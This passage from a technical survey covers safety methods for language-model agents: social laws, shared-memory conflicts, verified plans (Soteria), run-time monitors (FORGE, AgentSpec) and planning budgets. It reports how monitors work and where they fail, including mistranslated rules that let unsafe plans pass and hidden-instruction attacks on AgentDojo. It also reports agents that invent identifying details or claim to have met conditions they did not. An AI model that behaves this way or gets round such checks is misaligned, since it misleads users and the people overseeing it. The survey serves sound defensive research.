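Reduction techniques can help, but the difficulty is partly inherent. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies of specification, verification and enforcement for language-model agents. It points out that checking a property of several agents described separately is PSPACE-complete in the size of those descriptions, so no known method is fast in every case. Some questions about what a group of agents can bring about become undecidable when the agents can't observe each other's internal state, as is normal for language models. The two studies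 of multi-agent systems in the review avoided the problem by treating the whole system as one automaton. Even for single agents, the verified systems in the review handled plans of only 5 to 30 actions.

### Social laws

Designers can avoid the joint check by adopting a social law, which forbids certain actions to every agent in advance. If all the agents obey it, they can plan separately without getting in each other's way. Shoham and Tennenholtz proposed this approach in *On social laws for artificial agent societies* (1995) and studied traffic laws for mobile robots as their first application.

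Suppose ten robots share a floor of 10 × 10 squares, and a law requires them all to follow a single one-way loop through the hundred squares, advancing one square at every step. The gaps between them never change, so they can't collide. This two-line argument avoids having to check the 100¹⁰ combinations of the robots' positions. However, the law can make trips much longer. A robot that needs to reach the square directly behind it must travel 99 steps instead of one.

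A law for the rovers could let the intermediary deliver only in even-numbered time steps and the lander transmit only in odd-numbered ones. Each agent could then obey the invariance property by checking a clock. But the lander would lose half its transmission time even when the rover had nothing to deliver, and the law wouldn't guarantee the response property. The lander could pause in every even-numbered step.

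Several laws may prevent the same conflict, but some restrict the agents more than others. *Choosing social laws for multi-agent systems* (Fitoussi and Tennenholtz, 2000) proposes minimality and simplicity as criteria for choosing among them. A minimal law takes away no more freedom than necessary. In the disk and tape example, a ban on all deletion would keep the papers safe but make both agents useless. A ban on erasing tapes that hold a user's files is enough, and leaves the disk agent free to work.

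Some computational difficulty remains, because someone has to find a law that prevents conflicts while still letting every agent reach its goals. Finding one automatically is NP-complete, so again no known method is fast in every case. Galimullin and Kuijer's *Synthesizing Social Laws with ATL Conditions* shows that the problem remains NP-complete even for laws with much more expressive conditions on when an action is allowed. Designers do this work once, before deployment, rather than each time an agent makes a new plan.

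The approach also assumes that agents will follow the law they receive, as Tennenholtz (1998) noted. If different people design the agents, obeying may not be in every agent's interest. For example, a tape agent from another supplier, built to free as many tapes as possible, has no reason to obey a law that protects somebody else's files.

### Language-model agents that share a memory

Language-model agents are prone to such conflicts because they often spend seconds or minutes between reading a fact and acting on it. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (Khan, 2026) gives a hypothetical example in which several agents share a trip record. The flight agent reads the date as 14 June and starts drafting a booking. Meanwhile, the user changes the date to 21 June through another agent. The flight agent then books the 14th, although no component has malfunctioned. Khan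 also reproduced a real fault in deer-flow, an agent application from ByteDance, in which an update to shared data disappeared without any error.

Khan describes three further conflicts. A tool may disappear from the shared list after an agent has planned to use it. An agent may build on a result that another agent later withdraws. Outside effects, such as emails, may occur in a different order from the decisions behind them. A model checker produced an example of each conflict in models with two agents and at most four operations. So a very small model can be enough to expose a fault, even though proving a large system safe may be infeasible.

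Database designers have long faced similar problems, and Khan tested two of their remedies. An agent can lock the data it has read, so that others must wait until it has finished. Locking multiplied the cost by up to 1.6 with GPT-4o and up to 2.3 with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The agent can instead work without a lock, check just before writing whether anything it read has changed, and start again if so. Checking added about 8% to the number of tokens (the units of text that a model processes) on one type of task and no measurable overhead on the others. It would also have saved the papers, because whichever agent tried to finish second would have found that the other copy was gone.

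Such conflicts are much more common in some types of task than in others. In Khan's sessions with real models, agents acted on outdated data in 1%, 35% or 100% of cases, depending on the type, but he had designed the tasks at both extremes to produce those results. Checking before writing also has to cover actions outside the database, because restarting the flight agent's work doesn't cancel a booking it has already made.

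### Verifying a plan before and during execution

Harmful orderings within one agent's plan are easier to check for, because the checker needs only that plan. *SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this for language-model agents. A language model drafts the system's rules as logical formulas, using an organisation's written policy and tool descriptions, and people then compare the formulas with the policy clause by clause.

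One airline policy allows an agent to cancel a reservation only if the passenger hasn't flown any part of it. Another requires that the booking be less than 24 hours old. A language model asked to cancel a reservation might plan to look it up, calculate its age, and cancel if the age is at most 24 hours. Each call is valid on its own, and the airline's software would carry out the cancellation, even though the plan never checks whether the passenger has flown.

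Soteria requires the model to write its plan in a small programming language, with explicit states, tool calls and conditions for each branch. It then translates the plan into Dafny, a program verifier that uses automated theorem proving, and adds a log for every type of call that a rule mentions. At each point where the plan can end, Dafny must prove that every logged cancellation came after a flown-status check that returned a satisfactory result for the same reservation. The faulty plan's log of flown-status checks is empty, so the proof fails. Soteria reports the failed rule to the model, which can revise its plan up to eight times.

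Dafny also checks that each call meets its tool's preconditions and that the plan can't get stuck halfway. Soteria accepts only plans without loops, which makes response properties much easier to handle because every run must end, so "eventually" means "before the end". For example, one rule requires the agent to read a file back after writing it, and Dafny can check that every path to successful completion includes this step.

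The language model can depart from a verified plan, so Soteria also enforces the rules at run time. Before each tool call, a monitor adds the proposed call to the record of earlier calls and tests the formulas again. If the call would break one, the monitor blocks it and the agent receives the remaining steps of the plan as guidance. By default, the agent may deviate from the plan as long as it breaks no rule, for instance to look up a second reservation for the same customer. A stricter mode allows only the calls in the plan.

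He and colleagues tested Soteria on 207 tasks from three benchmarks: 50 in airline service, 114 in retail service and 43 from Toolathlon, a set of long tasks involving files, documents and command lines. They compared it with four alternatives. One gave the agent the policy only as text, one had a second language model judge each action, and two checked formal rules at run time without a verified plan. The table gives the safe success rate, which is the share of tasks the agent completed correctly without breaking a rule.

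| Model | Airline: best alternative | Airline: Soteria | Retail: best alternative | Retail: Soteria | Toolathlon: best alternative | Toolathlon: Soteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 50.0% | 60.0% | 20.2% | 35.1% | 2.3% | 11.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 36.0% | 62.0% | 38.6% | 45.6% | 2.3% | 16.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 30.0% | 70.0% | 31.6% | 56.1% | 4.7% | 9.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 56.0% | 88.0% | 46.5% | 90.4% | 11.6% | 18.6% |

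Agents using Soteria broke no rules in any of these tests. The gain in safe success is more informative, because He and colleagues counted violations with the same kind of formulas that the monitor enforces, and a monitor could also avoid violations by blocking everything. Enforcement did reduce the number of tasks completed on Toolathlon. Opus 4.6 completed 30.2% of those tasks without any guardrail, including tasks where it broke rules, and 18.6% with Soteria.

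Verifying plans before execution accounted for little of the improvement in compliance. On the airline tasks, GPT-5.4-mini committed 13 violations with an unverified plan, 10 with a verified plan, and 12 after reusable sub-plans for standard procedures were added. Only the run-time monitor brought violations to zero. The sub-plans did help with planning, raising the share of attempts that ended in a fully verified plan from 38 of 60 to 65 of 68. When the monitor blocked an action, the agent could use the plan to find another way forward. This matters because blocking unsafe actions often leaves an agent unable to finish safely, which researchers call the verifier tax.

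Planning and proving also cost money. Soteria raised the cost of running Opus 4.6 on an airline task from 32 cents without a guardrail to about 80 cents, because it makes a new plan at each turn of a conversation. On Toolathlon, where one plan is enough, Soteria reduced the cost from 97 to 43 cents by avoiding wasted steps.

### Proofs against the wrong rule

All these methods depend on somebody translating a rule or goal correctly into formal notation. *Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez et al., 2024) measured how well language models do this. The models received a correct action model and a plain-language description of a starting position and a goal. They had to write the start and the goal in PDDL, the standard language for planning problems, which builds on STRIPS. GPT-4o's output could be parsed in 96.1% of cases and solved by a planner in 94.4%, but it described the right problem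 in only 24.8%. Gemma 2 27B, the best model after extra training on the task, reached 34.2%.

The gap between 94.4% and 24.8% means that successful planning is poor evidence of a correct translation. In one of the benchmark's tasks, block 2 stands on block 3 and the goal is to turn the stack upside down. If a model writes the goal as "block 2 is on block 3", the goal already holds, so a planner will return an empty plan and a plan validator will accept it. Zuo and colleagues therefore compared each translation with a correct one. Since one goal can have many correct descriptions, their program first adds every fact that must be true whenever the goal is reached, then tests whether the two problems match object for object.

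These percentages don't show how well current models translate safety rules, because the models date from 2024, the tasks come from three toy domains, and the translations concerned goals rather than constraints. Many errors also occurred because the models added object types that the supplied action model didn't use, and scores rose considerably when the graders ignored this. Dantas and colleagues give the 24.8–34.2% figure their lowest certainty rating. For translation into temporal logic, which is closer to writing safety rules, they report 44.4% to 86.11% correct, depending on how the system resolved ambiguities.

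Mistranslating a rule into logic can make a proof worthless. For the rule "delete a file only after archiving it", a careless translator might write □(archive(f) → ◇delete(f)), which means that whenever the agent archives a file, it eventually deletes it. A plan that deletes a file without ever archiving it satisfies this formula, because the formula only requires something of the agent once it archives the file. The model checker will correctly report that the plan satisfies the formula, and the file will be lost. A harmless plan that archives the file and keeps it on disk would violate the formula.

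A second check can't catch an error in a formula that both checks use. Suppose the translator of the airline's cancellation rule leaves out the condition that both calls must concern the same reservation. An agent could then check one reservation and cancel another. Dafny would accept the plan before execution, and the monitor would allow the cancellation during it. Human review can miss such errors too. He et al. had people check Soteria's rules before the tests, but their audit of the results still found wrongly encoded and missing rules.

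Rules that are too strict are easier to discover than rules that are too weak, because the checker returns a counterexample only when it rejects a plan. If the plan was harmless, an engineer can read the counterexample and notice that nothing in it is wrong. Dantas and colleagues recommend testing and reviewing specifications as carefully as program code. One simple test is to give the checker a plan known to be bad. Under the mistranslated archive rule, the checker would accept the one-step deletion, which would immediately expose the mistake. However, such tests catch only the errors for which somebody has thought to write a bad plan.

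## Blocking unsafe actions as they are attempted

A run-time monitor doesn't need a complete plan. It needs only the next action and a record of what has happened so far, so it can protect agents that decide each step as they go, as most language-model agents do. Soteria's monitor follows the usual procedure:

1. The monitor intercepts an action that the agent proposes, before the action takes effect.
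2. It collects the facts that its rules mention, such as the arguments of the call, the current contents of the disk or database, and earlier events.
3. It evaluates the rules on those facts.
4. It allows the action, blocks it, replaces it with another, or asks a person to decide.

Whether a tool call is safe can depend on what the agent has already done, so a monitor that checks only the call itself cannot always tell safe from unsafe. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) presents a monitor called FORGE, which records messages, tool calls and results in a graph of which events may have influenced which. One of its rules blocks an email to an outside address if the agent has read both an untrusted document and a confidential file, but allows the email if the agent has read only one of them.

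If a FORGE rule denies an action, that action never runs, regardless of the language model's goal. This guarantee holds only if every relevant action passes through the monitor and the monitor's facts are correct, so it could still fail in the case of the half-written tape. Designers must also decide what happens if the check itself crashes. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, let the action go ahead in that case to avoid blocking legitimate work. Blocking the action would be safer for irreplaceable files.

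### A rule in AgentSpec

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, designed a small language for writing run-time rules. Their introductory example concerns an agent that can send money:

```
rule @inspect_transfer
trigger Transfer
check !is_to_family_member
enforce user_inspection
end
```

The trigger is the event that activates the rule, here an attempted transfer. The check is a condition, and the exclamation mark means "not". If the condition is true, the agent pauses and asks the user to confirm. A transfer to the user's son Bob goes through at once, but a transfer to a new colleague called Bob needs confirmation.

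AgentSpec can enforce a rule in three other ways: by stopping the task, running a predefined action, or having the language model reconsider its choice in light of the violation. For the disk agent, the trigger could be a deletion, the check could be "no complete copy on tape", and the enforcement could be to run the archive command. Checks are ordinary Python functions, so a programmer can make this one compare checksums instead of relying on the agent's record. A rule can also take effect when the agent is about to finish, which is the last chance to catch a file that it uncompressed and never recompressed.

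Wang and colleagues tested AgentSpec on a coding agent, a household robot and a self-driving system. The coding agent received 750 risky requests covering 25 kinds of danger and tried to run 422 programs. In two of the categories, none of the 58 programs contained the requested fault, and AgentSpec's rules flagged none of them. The rules flagged 91% of the programs in the other categories, although about one in six of the flagged programs were harmless. The robot carried out up to 79% of hazardous instructions, depending on the hazard, until AgentSpec was added. It then carried out none, but its success on safe tasks fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. The driving rules kept the vehicle within the law in all eight test scenarios. Checking the rules' conditions took one to three milliseconds in the coding and household tests, where the average run lasted 25 seconds for the coding agent and 10 seconds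 for the robot.

The researchers wrote these rules from descriptions of the dangers in the tests, so the results measure how well rules stop foreseen dangers. Rules written by a language model, OpenAI's o1, caught 87% of the risky programs but prevented violations in only five of the eight driving scenarios. One of its household rules banned all pouring, even to water a plant, whereas the hand-written rule checked what the liquid would land on.

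In the coding and household tests, the instructions themselves were harmful, so stopping was the right outcome. These tests don't show whether an agent can still finish a legitimate job after a monitor blocks one of its actions.

### Judges and shields

Some policies, such as requiring an action to match what the user meant, are hard to reduce to a condition on the current state and the call. A second language model can instead act as a judge that reads the policy and approves or rejects the proposed action. This saves people from writing formal rules, but the judge can misread the policy, and every decision requires another model call. NeMo Guardrails, which He and colleagues compared with Soteria, works this way.

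A fixed rule can also stop an agent from acting on a user's false claims. In one of Reddy and colleagues' airline tasks, the customer gives false information to obtain a cancellation that the policy forbids. Agents with a check that read the booking record handled all 16 attempts correctly, while agents without it succeeded at most once in 16. *Think Before You Act* (2026) combines the two methods, using a model-based judge, whose verdict must pass a probability threshold, and executable checks of facts about the tools' state.

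A belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent, an older type of agent, has goals, explicit beliefs about the world, and a library of plans written by its programmer. *Failure Handling in BDI Plans via Runtime Enforcement* (Ferrando and Cardoso, 2023) adapts safety shields, an idea from reinforcement learning, to these agents by attaching a temporal-logic formula to a plan. The shield checks each command against the formula while the plan or any of its sub-plans is running. If a command would break the formula, the shield blocks it, reverses the plan's earlier steps where possible, and has the agent try another plan for the same goal. It also records which plans have failed so that the agent doesn't repeat them.

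In one example, a rover has to inspect nuclear-waste barrels at points 1 and 3, and its shield requires the measured radiation to stay low. The short route runs through point 2. If the rover detects high radiation there, it goes back to point 1 and takes the longer route through point 4. The shield doesn't prevent the first exposure, because the rover must reach point 2 to take the measurement. It gives the agent another way to reach its goal only because a programmer has already written a second plan and listed how to reverse each action. Checking time grows in proportion to the number of commands, or faster when shielded plans are nested inside one another.

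### Finishing the job after a block

Customer-service benchmarks test whether agents can still complete legitimate tasks when some of their actions are blocked. τ²-bench gives an agent an airline's or a shop's database, a written policy and a customer played by another language model. Its airline tools generally carry out any well-formed request, even one that the policy forbids. Reddy and colleagues found that in 78% of its failures, GPT-4o-mini, a small model, left the database wrong without producing any error.

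Researchers added four fixed checks, which raised the model's success rate from 29.6% to 42.0% on the 50 airline tasks. A repeat with three times as many runs gave almost the same improvement. With GPT-5.2, the same checks raised success from 61.2% to 71.6%, but they didn't repeat that test. Blocking a forbidden change can improve success on the airline tasks because the change would have made the final database wrong. In the retail tasks, the tools already reject many forbidden requests, and extra checks brought no improvement.

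The individual checks varied widely in quality. Nearly all the improvement came from the cancellation check, which blocked 161 actions, all correctly. The baggage check blocked 42 actions, 40 of them wrongly. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) also tested checks on τ²-bench and found no significant effect, so checks are not guaranteed to improve the success rate even on this benchmark.

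Palumbo and colleagues tested FORGE on 50 airline and 114 retail tasks with Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The average success rate rose from 74.7% to 81.5% on the airline tasks and from 86.3% to 87.4% on the retail tasks, although Gemini's fell slightly on both. In the task-model pairs where FORGE blocked at least one action, the average rose by 31 percentage points for airline tasks and 8 for retail. FORGE typically took less than a millisecond to make a decision, and the whole system added less than 7% to running time and less than 4% to cost.

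The outcome was different on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers hide instructions in the material that an agent reads. With one FORGE policy, the share of attacks that succeeded against a GPT-4o agent fell from 14.1% to 0.9%, but the share of ordinary tasks completed when there was no attack also fell, from 83.7% to 62.5%. The policy probably also stopped actions that legitimate tasks needed, whereas in the airline tasks, breaking the policy often meant failing the task.

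### The verifier-tax study

*The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, March 2026) reported much worse results with two small open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download), GPT-OSS-20B with about 20 billion parameters and GLM-4-9B with about nine billion. The researchers tested each model with each of three designs on 50 airline and 115 retail tasks from τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench. They ran every combination three times, making 2,970 runs in total.

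In the basic design, the model's tool calls ran immediately. In the other two designs, the same model also acted as planner and verifier, and the verifier could reject a call up to three times in a turn. Both verifiers had general instructions, and one also had explicit safety rules. After three rejections, the last proposal went ahead anyway, but this happened in only 28 runs.

To calculate the safe success rate over n runs, let Rᵢ be 1 if run i ends with the correct database and 0 otherwise, and let Vᵢ be 1 if the agent broke a safety rule at least once and 0 otherwise. Then

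success rate = (1/n) Σᵢ Rᵢ,

safe success rate = (1/n) Σᵢ Rᵢ(1 − Vᵢ).

The difference between them is the unsafe success rate. The table compares the basic design with the verifier that had explicit safety rules.

| Model and tasks | Success: no verifier | Safe success: no verifier | Success: verifier | Safe success: verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% | 0.0% | 23.3% | 0.0% |
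| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.2% | 0.0% | 21.5% | 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% | 0.7% | 25.3% | 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 4.9% | 2.6% | 5.5% | 2.9% |

The verifier intercepted up to 94.1% of non-compliant proposals, with the highest rate for GPT-OSS-20B on the retail tasks. Yet safe success was below 5% in eleven of the twelve combinations of model, design and task type, and 5.3% in the other. The designs with a verifier used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens, extra computation that Sah and colleagues call a "tax".

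The study shows that blocking most bad proposals wasn't enough to make these agents finish safely. Safe success was already close to zero without a verifier, and adding the one with safety rules left it unchanged or slightly higher. These figures don't support Dantas and colleagues' summary of the study as showing that enforcement reduces safe success.

The agents that reached the goal unsafely had mostly used identifying details that neither the customer nor the records had supplied. The verifier's instructions exempted some kinds of call that the later audit covered, which probably explains part of the gap between the 94% interception rate and the near-zero rate of safe success. Sah and colleagues propose a fixed check that rejects any identifier the agent hasn't obtained from an earlier tool result.

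Few agents recovered after a block. Sah and colleagues report recovery rates ranging from 21% for GPT-OSS-20B on simpler tasks to nearly zero on retail tasks. GPT-OSS-20B's zero on retail tasks is based on only three rejections under a safety rule, and a broader measure of its recovery on those tasks gives 17%. These rates count any successful ending, safe or not. More attempts would probably not have helped. In the 28 runs where the verifier rejected three proposals in a row, it gave the same reason each time, and only one of those runs succeeded.

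These results can't show how stronger models respond to a block. The larger models in FORGE's tests completed most of their tasks, and with Claude Opus 4.6, even the best alternatives to Soteria safely completed about half of the airline and retail tasks. Those studies used different rules and audits, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but they make it unlikely that strong models typically complete fewer than 5% of tasks safely. At the time of their August 2026 review, Dantas and colleagues knew of no independent replication of the verifier-tax figures and gave the finding their lowest certainty rating.

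### What a block leaves undone

Blocking an action removes the effects that the agent's plan relied on. Suppose the disk agent plans to delete the papers and then install a large update in the space this frees. If a monitor blocks the deletion, the papers are safe, but the disk is still 94% full and the installation will fail. The agent needs another way to bring disk use below 90%, or it must give up the installation. Retrying the deletion, or looking for another command that deletes the folder, solves neither problem.

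Weld and Etzioni's planner makes such repairs while it is still building the plan. A monitor that can only allow or block actions leaves these repairs to the agent. By the time the monitor blocks an action, the agent may have already carried out earlier steps that make sense only if the blocked action follows.

Dantas and colleagues suggest that language models cope badly with refusals because a refusal puts the model in a situation that may have been rare in its training data. The model may then be more likely to choose badly, and each bad choice can lead to another unfamiliar situation. They present this as a hypothesis that no study in their review had tested.

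### Reasons and permitted alternatives

A monitor can usually report which condition failed, which would help the agent replan. Instead of "denied", the disk agent could receive the message "Deletion blocked: no complete copy on tape. You may archive the folder and try again." This approach worked well in FORGE's test on a group of agents that assess the side effects of drugs. The agents needed a supervisor's approval before consulting a database of drug labels, but without FORGE they made 40 unapproved queries in 15 runs. With FORGE, they received an explanation of each denial, asked for approval and tried again. No unapproved query went through, all 15 answers were still correct, and the average run took 67 seconds instead of 59.

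*LEANGUARD* (2026) compares denials with and without explanations. Explanations reduced blocked calls from 983 to 719, but agents still recovered from only 9.1% of denials, up from 5.5%. Overall task success rose from 68.9% to 70.9%, a difference that could be due to chance.

Error messages appear to help agents more when they name a usable next step than when they state only the cause. *MCP Error Messages Written for Developers Hurt the Most Capable Agents Most* (2026) tests messages about failed tool calls. When an agent lacked a permission, naming the login tool led to recovery in 53% of trials, compared with 28% for a vague request to re-authorise. When the message gave only the cause, agents gave up without a repair in at least 89% of trials. But a bad suggestion can be worse than none. Deleting an unsuitable terminal command from one message raised recovery by 37.5 percentage points.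 When the fault lay in the agent's own call, such as a wrong unit, the wording made little difference.

In *Outcome Monitors* (2026), listing permitted recovery actions raised the share of tasks completed from 10.9% to 28.1%. The obstacles in that study were silent tool failures, so the effect may differ when a policy blocks an action.

Some agents can't repair a rejected call even when given a good explanation. *What Stops a Small Language Model From Driving a Database Agent* (2026) found that giving a small model the information needed for the repair wasn't enough. One possible reason is that the rejected call stays in the prompt and the model copies it.

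Instead of relying on the agent's response, a monitor can supply the alternative action itself. Dantas and colleagues' review describes Agent-C, which intervenes while the language model is still writing a tool call and steers it towards one that obeys the rules. With GPT-5, Agent-C raised compliance from 83.7% to 100% and task completion from 66.1% to 70.6%. However, it replaces only single actions and doesn't revise the rest of the plan. No system in the review could generate a replacement for a whole segment of a plan.

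To suggest an alternative, the monitor also has to know one that is safe in the current state. Archiving is a poor suggestion if the tape is full, so the monitor should test its proposal against the same rules. The agent can also learn from an explanation which condition it has to satisfy, and an agent that invents details may claim to have satisfied it without doing so. The second check therefore has to read the tape or the database rather than rely on the agent's report.

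Sometimes the only permitted alternative to a blocked action is to decline the request. In one of Sah and colleagues' airline runs, a customer claimed to have booked ten hours earlier and demanded a full refund, but the record showed that the booking was more than 24 hours old. The verifier blocked the refund and cited the policy. The agent explained the rule, kept relying on the recorded date when the customer objected, and transferred the case to a person. The benchmark counted the run as a success.

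## Planning that does not finish in time

A monitor can block an action only after the agent proposes it. If the disk fills up while the agent is still planning, the monitor has nothing to block. An agent may have no plan when its deadline arrives, or it may have one that no longer fits because the world changed while it was planning. It may also repeat the same steps until its budget runs out or somebody stops it. Faster hardware makes missed deadlines and outdated plans less common, but it only makes an agent stuck in a loop use up its budget sooner.

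### Why planning time is hard to bound

The size of a planning problem is a poor guide to how long an agent will take to solve it. *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning* (Bylander, 1994) showed that merely deciding whether a STRIPS problem has a plan is PSPACE-complete. A computer can solve any problem in the class PSPACE with memory that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, but it may need time that grows exponentially with that size. The complete problems are the hardest in the class, in the sense that a fast method for one would give a fast method for all. Nobody has found such a method or proved that none exists.

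Planning remains PSPACE-complete even when each action has at most two preconditions and two effects. The disk agent's three actions stay within those limits, and its problem is easy only because it is tiny. A designer who builds a larger problem from equally simple actions has no guarantee that a planner will finish quickly.

One reason planning may not finish in time is that even the shortest plan can be extremely long. For example, suppose an agent has to turn on a row of switches that all start off. It can turn on a switch only if all the earlier ones are on, and doing so turns those earlier ones off. With three switches, the only plan is to press 1, 2, 1, 3, 1, 2, 1. With *n* switches, the plan has 2ⁿ − 1 steps, so forty switches need about 1.1 trillion steps.

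Bylander describes a search that handles very long plans in little memory. To find out whether a plan of at most N steps leads from one state to another, it tries every possible halfway state and checks each half the same way. It stores only one halfway state for each level of halving, or about forty for a plan of a trillion steps. But it may have to try an astronomical number of combinations.

Some restricted planning problems are easy to solve. An agent that rearranges stacks of blocks can put every block on the table and then build the required stacks from the bottom up. Finding the shortest plan, however, is NP-hard, so no known method does it quickly in every case. Accepting a longer plan can therefore save a lot of planning time.

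Researchers still don't know exactly which planning problems are easy. *Intermediate Results on the Complexity of STRIPS¹₁* (Edelkamp, Fink and colleagues, 2026) studies planning problems in which each action has one precondition and one effect, a class whose exact complexity remains open. With six variables, which allow only 64 states, establishing that no shortest plan has more than 39 actions took about two weeks on one processor core.

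These results concern the worst case, and planners solve many large problems quickly. But nobody can tell from a problem's size whether it can be solved quickly, which matters when an agent has a deadline. Recent progress on a related problem hasn't changed this. Aaronson (2026), in *Archive for the ‘Complexity’ Category*, reported that an OpenAI model had found an algorithm for 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem, that takes roughly exp(n/√log n) time. The algorithm is faster than experts had thought possible, but its running time still grows faster than any polynomial, and most computer scientists believe that PSPACE-complete problems are harder than 3-SAT.

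A language model avoids exhaustive search by generating a plan directly. But unless PSPACE-complete problems can be solved in polynomial time, no method can be both fast and correct on every planning problem, so a model that always answers quickly will sometimes be wrong.

### Answers that improve with time

*An Analysis of Time-Dependent Planning* (Dean and Boddy, 1988) introduced anytime algorithms, which always have an answer available. Its example is a robot that has to classify each object on a conveyor belt before the object reaches the end. A partition hides part of the belt, where someone puts objects on at irregular intervals. Sometimes several objects arrive close together and sometimes only one, so a classifier that always takes the same time will miss some objects and waste time on others.

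A performance profile describes how an algorithm's answer improves with computing time. In the disk example, if an exhaustive search through the subsets of forty files reports only at the end, the agent has no answer to use until it gets the optimal one after thirteen days. An anytime version could quickly list enough of the largest expendable files to bring disk use below 90% if removed, then look for swaps that cause less inconvenience. Most of the improvement would probably come early, with diminishing returns after that. Every interim list must also respect the agent's constraints, because the agent may have to act on it.

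When several problems compete for one processor and all have diminishing returns, Dean and Boddy's schedule gives each slice of time to the problem whose answer is improving fastest. Suppose two objects will reach the end of the belt in 20 seconds. The value of the robot's answer after *t* seconds is 1 − e^(−t/10) for one object and twice that for the other. The robot should spend about 13.5 seconds on the more valuable object and 6.5 on the other, because an extra moment on either would then add the same value. If the deadlines differ, the method works backwards from the last one, because once an object has gone, more time can only improve the answers for the others.

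### When to stop planning

Often there is no fixed deadline, but each second of delay has a cost. If q(t) is the quality of the plan after *t* seconds and c(t) is the cost of waiting that long, the plan's net value is

U(t) = q(t) − c(t).

When planning has diminishing returns and delay carries a constant penalty, the agent should stop planning once another moment would add less quality than the penalty for that moment. If plan quality after t seconds is q(t) = 1 − e^(−t/10) and the penalty is 0.02 per second, quality rises at a rate of 0.1e^(−t/10) per second. That rate falls to 0.02 at t = 10 ln 5, so the agent should stop after about 16 seconds.

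| Planning time | Quality | Cost of delay | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 0.39 | 0.10 | 0.29 |
| 10 seconds | 0.63 | 0.20 | 0.43 |
| 16 seconds | 0.80 | 0.32 | 0.48 |
| 20 seconds | 0.86 | 0.40 | 0.46 |
| 40 seconds | 0.98 | 0.80 | 0.18 |
| 50 seconds | 0.99 | 1.00 | −0.01 |

Stopping a few seconds early or late makes little difference. After 40 seconds the plan is nearly perfect, but the delay has cancelled most of its value. After 50 seconds the agent would have done better not to plan at all.

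Delay can also make the plan itself worse. Dean and Boddy considered a robot that takes its sensor readings once, when it starts to deliberate, and has to extrapolate from them. Suppose waiting does no harm in itself, but the chance that the readings still hold after *t* seconds is e^(−t/30), and an outdated plan is worthless. The expected quality, (1 − e^(−t/10))e^(−t/30), peaks at 0.47 after about 14 seconds and drops to 0.26 by 40 seconds. The agent could look again before acting, but it would have to replan if the plan were out of date, and it would never act if the world always changed faster than it could plan.

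All this assumes that the agent knows its performance profile. Engineers can estimate one by running the algorithm on many sample problems, often more than a thousand, but they must repeat this whenever the algorithm changes. An average profile also may not fit the particular problem being solved. *Meta-Level Control of Anytime Algorithms with Online Performance Prediction* (Svegliato, Wray and Zilberstein, 2018) proposes predicting the profile while the algorithm runs. Its program records the quality of the current answer about every tenth of a second, fits a curve to the record and extends it into the future. It stops when no later point on the curve has a higher predicted net value.

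The tests used travelling-salesman problems, which ask for the shortest tour of a set of cities. For 50 to 90 cities, the program lost an average of 1.1–1.6% of net value, compared with 1.8–3.7% for an earlier method that used precomputed profiles. A version that looked only one step ahead lost 14–37%. Such a rule tends to stop too early when the answer stays the same for a while before improving again.

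The method needs a way to score an unfinished answer. A tour can be scored by its length, but a half-written chain of reasoning has no comparable measure, so a language-model agent has to rely largely on its own estimate of how much work is left.

### Budgets and endless loops

Language models are bad at estimating the remaining cost of a task. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *BAGEN*, recorded runs by five models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on puzzles, search questions, software repairs and warehouse management. They then replayed each run and, at every intermediate step, asked the same model to give a range for the remaining cost or declare the task impossible. Every model underestimated the remaining cost more often than it overestimated it, on all four types of task. On software repairs, Opus 4.7 had the highest success rate, but its ranges contained the true cost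 only 30% of the time.

The models were also slow to detect failure. In runs that eventually failed, they still predicted success more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget. Stopping a run when the model predicted that success was impossible still saved 28–64% of the tokens used on failed runs, but it lowered the success rate by 1.6–4.2 percentage points. Extra training raised a small model's accuracy at judging whether a task was still feasible from 25.5% to about 90%, but the cost ranges it predicted were right at most 47% of the time.

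An agent in a loop spends its budget without getting closer to the goal. *Exploring Autonomous Agents* (Lu, Li and Huo, 2025) describes an agent that failed to find a column because the column's name contained an extra space. It then tried to retrieve the whole row, which also failed, and kept trying until it reached the limit on rounds. Lu and colleagues tested three agent frameworks with GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. For the one framework where they varied the limit, success rose quickly between three and ten rounds and barely improved after that. Their 34 tasks were short, though, and a limit of ten would cut off many useful coding sessions, which can need hundreds of tool calls.

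Some agents have no effective limit on how long they can run. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from the open-source project bisheng. Its code runs much the same cycle as Codex, calling the model again after each tool request, and only the model's output can end the loop. The code also contains a *break* statement, but it exits only an inner loop.

The total number of tokens sent in such a loop grows faster than the number of rounds, because every call resends everything before it. If each round adds 1,000 tokens, a hundred rounds send about five million.

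Most frameworks let developers limit the number of rounds, but Hou and colleagues point out that developers may leave the limit out, disable it or put it where it doesn't cover the loop. They wrote a program that traces the paths by which an agent's output can trigger further calls, including paths hidden inside a framework, and checks whether a limit covers each one. It flagged 74 possible faults in 6,549 code repositories, and manual review confirmed 68 of them, in 47 projects. The true number is probably higher, since the program checks only for loops visible in the code. It can't detect an agent that stays within its limit while making no progress.

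A monitor could look for repetition instead. *Probing an Embodied LLM* (2026) defines an action loop as a sequence of at least three actions that occurs at least twice in one trial. In its tests on a puzzle called the Lockbox, agents usually escaped these loops, but often too late to solve the puzzle within their budget. Success was lower where loops were more common (a correlation of −0.69), although harder puzzles could cause both the loops and the failures. Stopping every agent that repeats itself would be too crude, because it would also stop an agent that checks every minute whether a backup has finished. Lu and colleagues suggest stopping when an unresolved error keeps recurring.

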